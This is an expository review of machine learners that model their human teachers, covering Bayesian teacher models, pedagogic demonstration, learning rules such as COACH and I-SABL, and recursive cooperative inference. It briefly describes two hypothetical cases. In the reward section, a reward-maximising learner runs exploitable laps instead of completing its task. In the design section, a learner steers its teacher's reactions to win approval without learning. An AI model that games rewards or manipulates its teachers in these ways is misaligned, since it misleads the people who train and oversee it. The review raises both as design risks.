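# Machine Learners That Model Their Human Teachers

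## What it means for a machine to model its teacher

Machine teaching means training a machine through deliberately chosen input. A person, the teacher, supplies examples, answers, demonstrations, corrections or praise, and a machine, the learner, changes its behaviour in response. Most learners treat this input as plain data. They take a labelled example as a fact about the task and infer nothing from the teacher's choice of that example over another. But the teacher usually had a reason for the choice, based on some idea of what the machine already gets right and how it learns. A learner that models its teacher can make use of that reason and may learn more from less input, though it may also draw false conclusions from good teaching if its model is wrong.

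### A classifier and its two teachers

Jill Watson is a program that answers students' questions in university courses. It first sorts each question into one of 26 categories. For example, "How do I turn in an assignment?" belongs under "submission". *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching* (Taneja, Sikka and Goel, 2022) presents an interface through which a person can teach the program to sort questions. The system shows the person a question it can't classify confidently, the five most likely categories, and its confidence in each. It also shows how much each word affects the classification, which it measures by deleting the word and calculating the change in the predicted probabilities.

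The teacher can skip the question. Otherwise the teacher gives the right category, marks which words matter and which don't, and approves replacements for the important ones, such as "submit" or "give" for "turn". The program uses these marks to write extra training sentences, swapping in the approved replacements for the important words and letting a language model fill in the unimportant ones. One teacher's marks produced an average of 16 variations per question.

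Only two people taught the system, each using a little over 200 questions. Both had co-written the paper and knew how the system worked and which figures they would report, and Taneja and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured their results. The error rate was 14.9% lower, in relative terms, than with plain labelling in random order, and 4.2% lower than with active learning, where the program selects the questions and the person only labels them. Giving the extra feedback took one teacher about eight times as long as plain labelling and the other about four times. Yet the quicker teacher, who spent roughly 50 seconds on a question compared with the other's 90, got a similar reduction in error per minute of work.

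The two taught differently, but a considered mark and a hasty one had the same effect on the learner's training. The program also learned nothing from skips, although a teacher who sees its prediction and moves on may be doing so because the prediction was right. Taneja and colleagues did not build a learner that models its teacher, but they suggest that, once researchers understand what different teaching behaviours imply, a future learner might form a mental model of its human teacher and use it to manage expectations and adapt. They write that this would lead to "a mutual theory of mind".

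### What the teacher knows and the learner does not

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses an exercise to show how much well-chosen examples can help a learner. The learner has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, with negative cases below it and positive cases above. If the examples arrive at random, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can choose its own questions, it needs about 10, since each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

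Zhu and colleagues turn this into a general problem. The teacher looks for the data set D that minimises

TeachingRisk(θ) + η · TeachingCost(D),

where θ is whatever the learner's algorithm makes of D, the risk measures how far θ falls short of what the teacher wanted, and η sets the price of each additional bit of teaching. A model of the learner sits inside this formula, because the teacher cannot work out θ without knowing the learning algorithm. There is no model of the teacher anywhere in it. In the vast majority of settings that Zhu and colleagues survey, the student does not anticipate being taught at all.

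### Theory of mind, one-way and mutual

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and to predict its actions from them. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can have one. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) requires a machine theory of mind to explain why people act as they do as well as predict what they will do. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost et al., 2025) argues in effect that machines only predict behavior, and that researchers mistake this for real attribution of mental states. The dispute matters little for teaching, because a learner benefits if it can predict how the teacher's input depends on what the teacher wants, whatever that ability is called. The learner's "beliefs" can simply be probabilities assigned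 to hypotheses.

The mutual version comes from *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2022) and has three elements. Interpretation is each party's picture of the other, including how it thinks the other sees it. Feedback is what each says and does based on that picture. Mutuality means that each side's feedback keeps changing the other's interpretation. In a conversation, the machine first forms an interpretation of the user. The user then recognises from its response how it has understood her, and her follow-up leads the machine to revise its interpretation.

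Wang and Goel illustrate the construction stage with Jill Watson again. Students rated the program every two weeks over ten weeks of a course, and the researchers compared the ratings with the wording of the students' posts to it. Students who used more distinct words per post tended to find it less intelligent and less likeable. Regressions on such features, with controls for the week and for each student's usual wordiness, accounted for 85 to 95% of the variation in the ratings. Those figures measure how well the regressions fit the existing data, not how well they would predict new students' ratings, but they suggest that how people write to a machine reflects what they think of it.

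*Bridging the Gap*, by Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, reserves the term for cases where each party has an explicit model of the other and can see and update the model the other holds. This is a demanding standard for teaching, because the machine would also have to see the person's model of it. A looser definition is enough here. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between users and assistants, each party holds a theory of the other's mind and revises it from the other's feedback. The question sorter only partly meets this definition, because its teacher can inspect the learner's state but the learner has no model of the teacher.

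### Counting the layers

"The teacher thinks that the learner knows" describes one mental state about another, and researchers number such layers in conflicting ways. *HI-TOM* (2023), a test for language models, counts every mental state in the sentence, so a question about what Anne thinks Sally thinks about Isabella's search is third-order. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) counts the same way and classes Bob's knowledge that Alice knows some fact as second-order. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same structure first-order in its text but lists it as order 2 in a table. Work on robot learners tends to start counting one step later. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), a second-order learner models the teacher's beliefs about the learner, which makes three mental states if the learner's own is included.

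The robotics method of counting orders suits teaching best, and this report uses it from here on. It counts only the layers inside the model, excluding the learner's own act of modelling.

| What the learner represents | Order | Mental states in total, counting the learner's own |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn in" signals a question about submission | zero | one |
| The teacher wants "turn in" sorted under submission | first | two |
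| The teacher thinks the learner has not grasped this yet | second | three |

### The teacher model as a likelihood

A program needs a teacher model it can calculate with, and most researchers get one from Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a prior, the probability that the learner gives to each hypothesis before any input arrives. It multiplies the prior by a likelihood, the probability that this input would have come if the hypothesis were true. After rescaling so that everything sums to one, the result is the posterior, the learner's new probability for the hypothesis. With h for a hypothesis about what the teacher wants and d for the input:

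P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the teacher model. It specifies what this teacher would do if she wanted h.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the role of the likelihood with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden, and the teacher walks on the pavement. The probability of her doing so is 1 if grass is forbidden, and ½ if grass is allowed and she is simply on her way somewhere. The posterior probability that grass is forbidden is therefore (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½), or 2/3.

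This calculation assumes a literal teacher, one who does the task or reports the facts without adapting anything to the learner. A pedagogic teacher picks her input for its effect on the learner's beliefs. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, point out that {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally probable as random draws of even numbers, but that nobody trying to teach the concept would choose the former, which suggests "the number 2". They write the teacher's choice as

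P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

She favours whatever input would lead the learner to h, and more strictly so as α grows. On the lawn, a literal learner who sees her on the grass is certain that grass is allowed, and one who sees her on the pavement gives that only 1/3. If grass is allowed and α is 1, she therefore prefers grass to pavement by three to one. If α is very large, she always takes the grass. A learner that sees her on the pavement should conclude different things in each case:

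| Assumed teacher | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Resulting belief that grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Pedagogic, α = 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Pedagogic, α very large | 0 | 1 |

The prior and the demonstration are the same in every row. Only the likelihood differs.

A literal learner interprets all input as if it came from a literal teacher, while a teacher-aware learner (Milli and Dragan say "pedagogic robot") interprets it as if it came from a pedagogic one. The literal learner also has a teacher model, because it assumes that nobody is adapting anything for its benefit, and that assumption can be wrong. A mismatch between the teacher model and the actual teacher is called misspecification. In the lawn example, a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher concludes too little from the pavement, and a teacher-aware learner with a literal teacher concludes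 too much.

Milli and Dragan call the literal pair level 0 and the pedagogic pair level 1, though they note that the starting number is arbitrary. The levels count rounds of adaptation, not orders of theory of mind. The literal learner at level 0 already has a first-order model, since it reasons about what the teacher wants. The teacher-aware learner at level 1 has a fixed second-order component, because it assumes that the teacher pictures a literal learner.

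### Goal, method and beliefs about the learner

A model of a teacher can include her goal, her way of teaching, and her beliefs about the learner, and a system may represent any of these without the others. Her goal is what she wants taught, such as the right category for a question or whether grass is allowed. Working out which outcomes a person values from their behaviour or feedback is called reward inference, and much of the research on robot learners aims only at this. Her way of teaching is how she turns the goal into input, including whether she adapts the input to the learner, how carefully she marks words, and what she tends to skip. The two teachers of the question sorter differed in their way of teaching, though they presumably agreed on nearly every label.

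A teacher's beliefs about the learner matter because even with the right goal and a sound method, she can mislead the learner if she is wrong about how it works. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a learner estimates the slope of a line with an algorithm that shrinks every estimate towards zero. From a single example (x, y), it estimates the slope as xy / (x² + λ), where a larger λ means more shrinkage. The true slope is 1. The teacher exaggerates her example to offset the shrinkage, but she thinks λ is 1 when it is really 2. She therefore gives the example (1, 2), and the learner estimates a slope of 2/3. If the learner knew which λ she had assumed, it could work out that she meant to teach a slope of 2 / (1 + 1) = 1, treat the example as if it were (1, 3), and get the slope right.

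Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, grade systems by how much they assume about the user. The lowest grade uses a model of the user that never adapts to the individual. The second learns a profile of the user's preferences. The third assumes a user who plans around a system that stays the same, and the highest assumes a user who plans around a system that she knows is adapting to her. They place most existing work in the lower two grades. In their small trial, a guessing game with ten players, people did better with a program that assumed they had a model of it than with one that learned only a profile.

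### The designer's decisions

The designer of such a learner must first consider how people actually teach. There is evidence that people choose more revealing demonstrations when they know someone will learn from them, but a formula for the ideal teacher may still describe real teachers badly. The designer must then decide whether the learner should interpret a demonstration as someone doing a task or as a message about the task. The same decision applies to answers and examples, and interpreting them as messages could reduce the number the learner needs.

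All of this presumes that the designer knows what kind of teacher the machine will have, which is often not the case. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of learning from corrections, warns that a mismatch between assumed and actual teaching can eliminate the benefit of modeling the teacher. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. The designer therefore needs either a way to interpret teaching that still works when its assumptions about the teacher are wrong, or enough data on real teachers to fit the model to them. Fitting the model takes time, and the result may not carry over to the next person.

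When a teacher has false beliefs about the learner, the learner can silently correct for them, as in the case of the slope, or it can tell the teacher what it has understood so that she corrects them herself. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) takes the second approach, and cites a study in which well-chosen statements of this kind led people to teach more informatively. But a learner that can predict and steer its teacher's reactions could also use that ability to win approval without learning the task, so the designer has to decide what the teacher model may be used for. The designer also has to test the system, and better performance on the task is stronger evidence than a good forecast of the teacher's next move. The designer needs those results to judge whether the teacher model was worth having, or whether a literal learner and a clearer interface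 would have served the teacher as well.

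## How people teach machines

A model of the teacher is only worth building if people teach in regular ways that a literal learner misreads or overlooks. Researchers have found several such habits and built learning rules around some of them. But the evidence is narrow given the number of papers, because the cognitive scientist Mark Ho is an author of most of the studies below, and many of them rely on online workers training a cartoon dog on a small grid.

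### Showing a task

The formula for a pedagogic teacher predicts that people will demonstrate a task differently when they know someone will learn from the demonstration. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2016 with two experiments, each with 60 online participants. In the first, people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid a bonus for reaching it. They told the other group to "show your partner" where it was, and the bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing the moves.

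The people who were showing tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early, even though any path that ends at the goal reveals it. To reach a goal above and to the right, they would go up first, because going right first looked like heading for another goal in the lower right corner. For two of the goals, which came up three times each, they took a revealing route 1.82 times out of three on average, compared with 1.05 in the other group. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, though the formula had not predicted this.

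The second experiment gave people more to convey. Some tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each colour was either safe or cost two points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it made detours across the safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and walked back and forth where two safe colours met. The demonstrators revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others, and both groups won about the same number of points.

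The detours work because crossing orange twice gives an observer strong evidence that orange is safe. Someone heading for the goal would be unlikely to do that if orange lost them points. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, a form of reward inference that assumes the person is simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true values better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. A literal learner can therefore benefit from good teaching without recognising it as teaching. But the researchers had barred the algorithm from giving any colour a positive value. Without that restriction, a literal learner might conclude that a person circling on orange was collecting points there.

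### Praise as a comment on the action

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. An obvious way to teach such a program is to have a person give the reward. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people give rewards that a learner could safely maximise or use rewards to signal that an action was right or wrong.

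In one experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog was supposed to start at the bottom left, go up twice and right twice, and enter a house, staying out of a garden that covered the other four tiles. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each and responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

Suppose the teacher gives one point for every correct move and takes one away for every wrong move. A dog could follow the path for three moves, cut down through the garden for two, and step back out to the start. Leaving the garden counts as a correct move, so the lap earns 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 points, and the dog can repeat it forever. A learner that maximises reward would learn to run laps and put off entering the house.

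People's actual feedback had the same flaw. This lap earned 1.20 points on average. The researchers also asked each person which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would enjoy overall, and used the answers to judge whether the longer loops would give a net reward. By this measure, 36 of the 39 people had made at least one loop worth repeating. The result did not depend on the kind of reward. Among 80 new participants, 36 of the 40 who used shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits produced a loop with a net reward, as did 35 of the 40 who used only scolding and praise. *Punishment*, a study of how people discipline one another, similarly reports that people expect a punishment with no cost but a clear message to work as well as a costly one.

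The loops do not harm a learner that treats praise as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wants. It infers that behaviour using Bayes' rule, and its model of the teacher can be as crude as "she rewards the right action and punishes the others".

Maximising reward can also work, provided the learner is short-sighted. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people to train dogs that ran on Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate of the total reward that each action will eventually bring, and updates it after every move:

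new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (reward + γ · best estimate at the next tile).

The learning rate α sets how far new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The dog stood on a row of four tiles with a door at the right end and had to learn to go right from every tile. Because the dog started next to the door, the teacher first had to lure it left and then reverse that lesson.

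Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train all their Q-learners equally fast, in 11 steps on average. If people did better with some learners than with others, this would suggest which kind they had in mind. People successfully trained about half the learners when the discount factor γ was 0, but only 22 to 25% when it was 0.9. Successful training took a little over 20 steps. The researchers discarded every learner that succeeded in fewer than 11 steps as a fluke. But 11 is only the ideal teacher's average, so people probably did somewhat better than these figures suggest.

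Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a predictable learner that responds to immediate reward, which fits the view that praise is a comment on the latest action. But two learners built to treat rewards as signals succeeded 26 to 33% of the time, less often than the short-sighted Q-learner. This may be because the task involved reversing an early lesson. Those two learners added up or averaged all past feedback on an action, so the early lesson kept its weight after the teacher had begun to reverse it. The Q-learners, with an α of 0.9, kept only a tenth of the old estimate at each update.

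### Feedback that depends on progress

People also give smaller rewards as a learner improves. In two further experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants trained one dog that, without their knowledge, followed a script and got better each day. After seven perfect days, they still rewarded correct steps, but less than before, and the lap through the garden no longer earned a detectable net reward. They may have got bored, or may have been judging each step against what the dog could already do.

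MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, separated these explanations by having everyone judge the same step. They told online workers that a dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing some green tiles. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green tiles but isn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated its first step +9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright, and −10.8 if good.

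An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action can't make sense of this. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the learner nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 0 and the middle action has an advantage of +5. Once the learner has switched to the best action, V is about 10 and the same middle action has an advantage of −5. The advantage of the best action meanwhile shrinks from 10 to 0, so a teacher who follows the formula gradually stops praising it.

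The dog experiment supports the change of sign but not the whole formula. A dog that repeats its usual step has an advantage of zero, yet people marked the alright dog down by 18 points, apparently to punish it for failing to improve.

COACH, the learning rule that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, works in four steps:

1. The learner takes action a in situation s with probability π(s, a), which depends on a set of adjustable parameters θ.
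2. The teacher responds with a positive or negative number f. No response counts as zero.
3. The learner calculates ∇π(s, a), the direction in which to shift θ to make that action more likely. It divides this by π(s, a), so that an action doesn't gain ground merely because the learner takes it often.
4. It changes θ by α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), where α is again a learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely.

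If the teacher's feedback matches the advantage on average, these changes lead to a local optimum, a way of behaving that no small adjustment can improve. The teacher has to estimate the learner's usual behaviour by watching it, and she may misjudge it. She also takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the version of COACH for robots credits her feedback to an action a few steps back and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it.

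A wheeled robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an earlier system that treats feedback as a fixed score for an action, learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up in stages. Rewards could even make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for the same thing. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports, so the test doesn't show how well beginners would do.

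### Silence

COACH learns nothing when the teacher gives no feedback. That suits a teacher who stops praising behaviour once it has become routine. But many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, so a learner that disregards their silence misses the signal that it did something wrong.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe each teacher with three numbers. The first, ε, is the probability that she misjudges an action. The other two are the probabilities that she stays silent after an action she considers right, μ₊, or wrong, μ₋. Then

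P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋,

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Suppose a teacher misjudges 5% of actions, and ignores 10% of those she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong. She will then be silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner thought an action had a 50% chance of being right, her silence should lower that to 14%. If the 10% and 90% were swapped, her silence should raise it to 86%. If she ignored right and wrong actions equally often, the learner could infer nothing from her silence about whether the action was right.

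The learner isn't given these habits in advance, so I-SABL, a program by Loftin and colleagues, infers them. It starts with an estimate of which actions are right and calculates how often the teacher was silent after right actions and after wrong ones. It then uses those rates to interpret her silences and revise the estimate, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

In tests, volunteers trained an agent to chase away objects that approached from 12 positions. A simpler version of I-SABL, which ignored silence, learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions. Two programs that averaged feedback as numerical reward did so in 17% and 19%. None of the three interpreted silence as approval or disapproval, so the gain came from treating feedback as evidence. In a second test, I-SABL learned all the responses in half of its sessions, significantly more often than the simpler version,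 and in fewer steps. The two were equally quick to get three-quarters of the responses right, probably because I-SABL needs a fair amount of explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. Most teachers in that test rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, a pattern that makes silence informative.

Silence late in training is harder to interpret. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note that people give plenty of feedback at first and very little later, and suggest that they get tired. They filmed 561 museum visitors aged 6 to 72 training a program to play a Mario game, and used the recordings to predict from a trainer's face whether the feedback was positive or negative. The program learned only from key presses in the live sessions, but in a simulation, a program could learn from the predictions alone. A camera might therefore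 help a learner distinguish a satisfied teacher from a tired one.

### Words

Teachers who can talk do more than praise and scold. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 online participants into 104 teams, each with a teacher and a human learner. In each of ten episodes, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see how many points each shape was worth, from −10 to 10. The teacher then sent the learner chat messages.

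The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort the messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback, such as "Keep it up excellent", appeared in 63% of episodes. Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", appeared in 34%, and imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%. Some episodes contained more than one form. Imperative feedback may have been rare because, in this game, it is easier to describe a valuable shape than to spell out the best set of objects to collect.

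Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first and moved to evaluation as their learners improved. They went back to descriptions on the sixth level, where learners scored badly. A system that accepts only praise and blame would therefore miss the most informative messages, which tend to come at the start.

Sumers and colleagues built learners that accept all three forms. Each learner first estimates how positive a message is, then works out which objects it refers to. "Good job" refers to everything the robot has just collected, "top left" to the objects in that corner, and "yellow" to every yellow object anywhere. The learner then looks for values for colours and shapes that would explain how positive or negative the teacher was about those objects. With a few extra assumptions about how people converse, the learner performed nearly as well as human learners, even though the humans could also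 see their scores.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, offer a reason for choosing one form over another. They imagine a speaker who knows which mushrooms are good and is helping a listener pick some. If the listener will make H choices before getting more advice, the value of a remark is

(1/H) · (benefit for the present choice) + (1 − 1/H) · (average benefit for a future choice).

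When the speaker considers only the listener's present choice (H = 1), the best remark names the mushroom to pick. As H grows to include later choices, a remark such as "green ones are good" becomes more valuable because it also applies to mushrooms the listener hasn't seen yet. In an experiment, this model predicted what human speakers said. An instruction may therefore indicate that the teacher expects to keep supervising, which a learner that takes the instruction literally would miss.

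### The moment of a correction

A person who takes hold of a robot's arm shows it where to go, and her timing also reveals something. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) extends the study of teaching habits to when people choose to correct a robot. It uses recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it placed blocks into coloured holes. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or for the wrong hole, and participants could step in whenever they liked, making 3,585 corrections in total. The researchers had told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, but its movements followed a script.

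Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict when a person would intervene, given the robot's path and the true goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the path and the time of the intervention. If someone grabs the robot's arm early as it heads for the red hole, red is probably not the goal, because few people would interrupt a robot that was going to the right place.

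When a correction starts, the robot can also infer the goal from where the person grasps the arm and which way she first pushes it. Combining this information with the timing of the correction gave better estimates than either alone, but only when the data excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the path. With those included, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. Timing can therefore help a robot respond sooner, but only when the person intervenes reasonably early, and many people waited until the robot had almost finished. The researchers tested this on recorded data and have not yet tried it on a robot in use.

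Many models of correction assume that people intervene according to how inefficient the robot's path is. A predictor of interventions that used this feature alone did worse than one that also used others, such as whether the robot was moving straight towards the goal and whether its motion was steady. In earlier work the same group found that people intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. An early correction may therefore partly reflect the person's opinion of the robot.

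### How much teachers differ

People teach differently even in simple tasks. When Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 dog trainers by how they gave feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backwards, and punished any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. A learner that takes praise to mean "that was the right move" would interpret the first group correctly but draw false conclusions from the second.

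Loftin and colleagues found that the mix of strategies also depends on who is teaching. They classified each session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the right actions and to more than half of the wrong ones:

| Teachers | Responded to both | Mainly to right actions | Mainly to wrong actions | Rarely to either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (227 sessions) | 41% | 55% | 3% | 1% |
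| Paid online workers (519 sessions) | 86% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

Loftin and colleagues recruited some of their volunteers from dog-training communities. In the first of their two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to reward right actions and ignore wrong ones. The learner's appearance mattered less, as paid workers used much the same strategies whether it looked like a dog or a robot. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions relied mainly on reward, compared with 10 to 14% without the cry, but the researchers' tests could not rule out chance.

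Teachers also make mistakes, and some change their approach partway through. The volunteers gave the wrong response about 8.5% of the time, and the workers in one study about 3.4%. Roughly 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study followed a single strategy. The most common change was from only giving rewards to also punishing errors, perhaps because errors stood out more once the agent was mostly right.

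These differences make it risky to build one average teacher into the learner. A learner tuned to the volunteers would take silence as a sign of disapproval. Most of the paid workers responded to right and wrong actions alike, so their silence would carry little information, and the same learner could abandon correct actions.

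## Reading demonstrations as deliberate teaching

Only some teachers habitually ignore mistakes. A learner can also assume, more generally, that the teacher chose a demonstration because of what the learner would conclude from it. The learner then works out what a teacher with this aim would have done under each hypothesis and compares that with what the teacher actually did.

### From doing to showing

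The calculation has four steps, each using the result of the one before. As before, h is a hypothesis about what the teacher wants taught, d is a demonstration, and P(h) is the learner's prior. T₀ and L₀ stand for the literal teacher and learner, T₁ for the pedagogic teacher, and L₁ for the teacher-aware learner.

1. T₀(d | h) is the probability that a literal teacher produces d if h is true. For a path of several moves, Ho and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the single moves, each of which is proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q is the total reward she can expect after that move if she then plays well, and λ is the noise in her choices. If λ is close to 0 she always makes a best move, and if it is very large she moves at random.
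2. L₀(h | d) is the literal learner's posterior, which it gets from Bayes' rule with T₀ as the likelihood.
3. The pedagogic teacher chooses by the formula given earlier, with α for her strictness. Written in full, it is T₁(d | h) = L₀(h | d)^α / Σ L₀(h | d′)^α, where the sum runs over every demonstration d′ she could have given.
4. L₁(h | d) is the teacher-aware learner's posterior, which it gets from Bayes' rule with T₁ as the likelihood instead.

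The sum in step 3 requires the learner to list the demonstrations that the teacher could have given but didn't. On a grid that list is endless, because the teacher can walk in circles. Ho and colleagues keep only paths up to a maximum length that have at least a small probability under some hypothesis.

Step 3 also ignores any reward the teacher gives up to make a demonstration more informative. Milli and Dragan use a later version of the model in which the teacher receives the normal reward for each move, plus κ times the resulting increase in the literal learner's belief in the truth. The larger κ is, the more she will favor informative moves over efficient ones, as people did when they made detours across safe tiles.

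### What each mistake costs

For the robot on the lawn, with the same even odds as before and a pedagogic walker who always takes the grass if she may (α is very large), the four steps give:

| | Grass | Pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal walker's choice if grass is allowed (T₀) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal walker's choice if grass is forbidden (T₀) | 0 | 1 |
| Literal learner's belief that grass is allowed, after seeing this (L₀) | 1 | 1/3 |
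| Pedagogic walker's choice if grass is allowed (T₁) | 1 | 0 |
| Pedagogic walker's choice if grass is forbidden (T₁) | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher-aware learner's belief that grass is allowed, after seeing this (L₁) | 1 | 0 |

After a walk on the pavement, both learners think it more likely that grass is forbidden. If the robot only had to name the likelier rule, the two would do equally well. The difference appears when the robot has to act and the stakes are uneven. Suppose the grass is a short cut worth 3 points if it is allowed, crossing it when it is forbidden costs 1 point, and the pavement is worth 0. Having seen a walk on the pavement, the literal learner expects ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓ of a point from the grass, so it crosses. The teacher-aware learner stays off. Averaged over the two possible rules, they earn:

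| | Literal walker | Pedagogic walker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher-aware learner | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A literal learner watching a pedagogic walker misses her message and tramples the grass she was careful to avoid. A teacher-aware learner watching a literal walker gives up the short cut whenever she happened to take the pavement. At these stakes, the teacher-aware learner does better on average if more than a third of walkers are pedagogic. Other stakes would move that threshold, but Milli and Dragan prove that the lower left figure can never exceed the upper right one.

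The teacher-aware learner's mistake is also harder to undo. If a literal walker takes the pavement on Monday and the grass on Tuesday, the learner has already ruled out the only hypothesis that could explain Tuesday's walk, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. A learner that assumes a less exacting teacher, with α at 1, can recover. After Monday's walk it still gives a 1/5 chance that grass is allowed, and Tuesday's walk raises that to 1.

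### Carrying the recursion to its end

The recursion can continue past step 4. A teacher who knows that her learner is teacher-aware could choose demonstrations with that in mind, and the learner could then take her choice into account. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed that teachers and learners behave as if they had reached a fixed point, where another round would change nothing. They pointed out that people could behave this way without going through the rounds in their heads.

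In the lawn example with α at 1, after the learner sees a walk on the pavement, its belief that grass is allowed falls with each round of reasoning, from 1/3 to 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 and so on towards 0. Many rounds of reasoning about a moderately helpful teacher therefore lead to the same conclusion as a single round about a perfectly strict one.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, measure how well such a pair communicates by the average probability that the learner infers what the teacher meant. For the walker and the robot, this is 2/3 when both are literal, 4/5 after one round, 6/7 after two, and 1 in the limit. They prove that when there are as many demonstrations as hypotheses and the priors are flat, communication becomes perfect if and only if there is exactly one way to match each hypothesis with a different demonstration that is possible under it. The lawn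 example has only one such matching, because a walker who obeys the rule cannot demonstrate "forbidden" by walking on the grass.

Another of their examples shows how much the learner's half of the reasoning can add. The learner has to find a cut-off of 1, 2 or 3, where numbers below the cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. The teacher can only show that 0 is negative and that one of 1, 2 or 3 is positive. She picks the best pair for each cut-off, but a literal learner who sees that 3 is positive can't rule out any of the three. Yang and colleagues calculate that a literal learner infers the right cut-off with an average probability of 61%. Their theorem implies that the full recursion would raise this to 100%. A learner who sees that 3 is positive would then conclude that the cut-off is 3, because the teacher would have had a clearer pair to show for 1 or 2.

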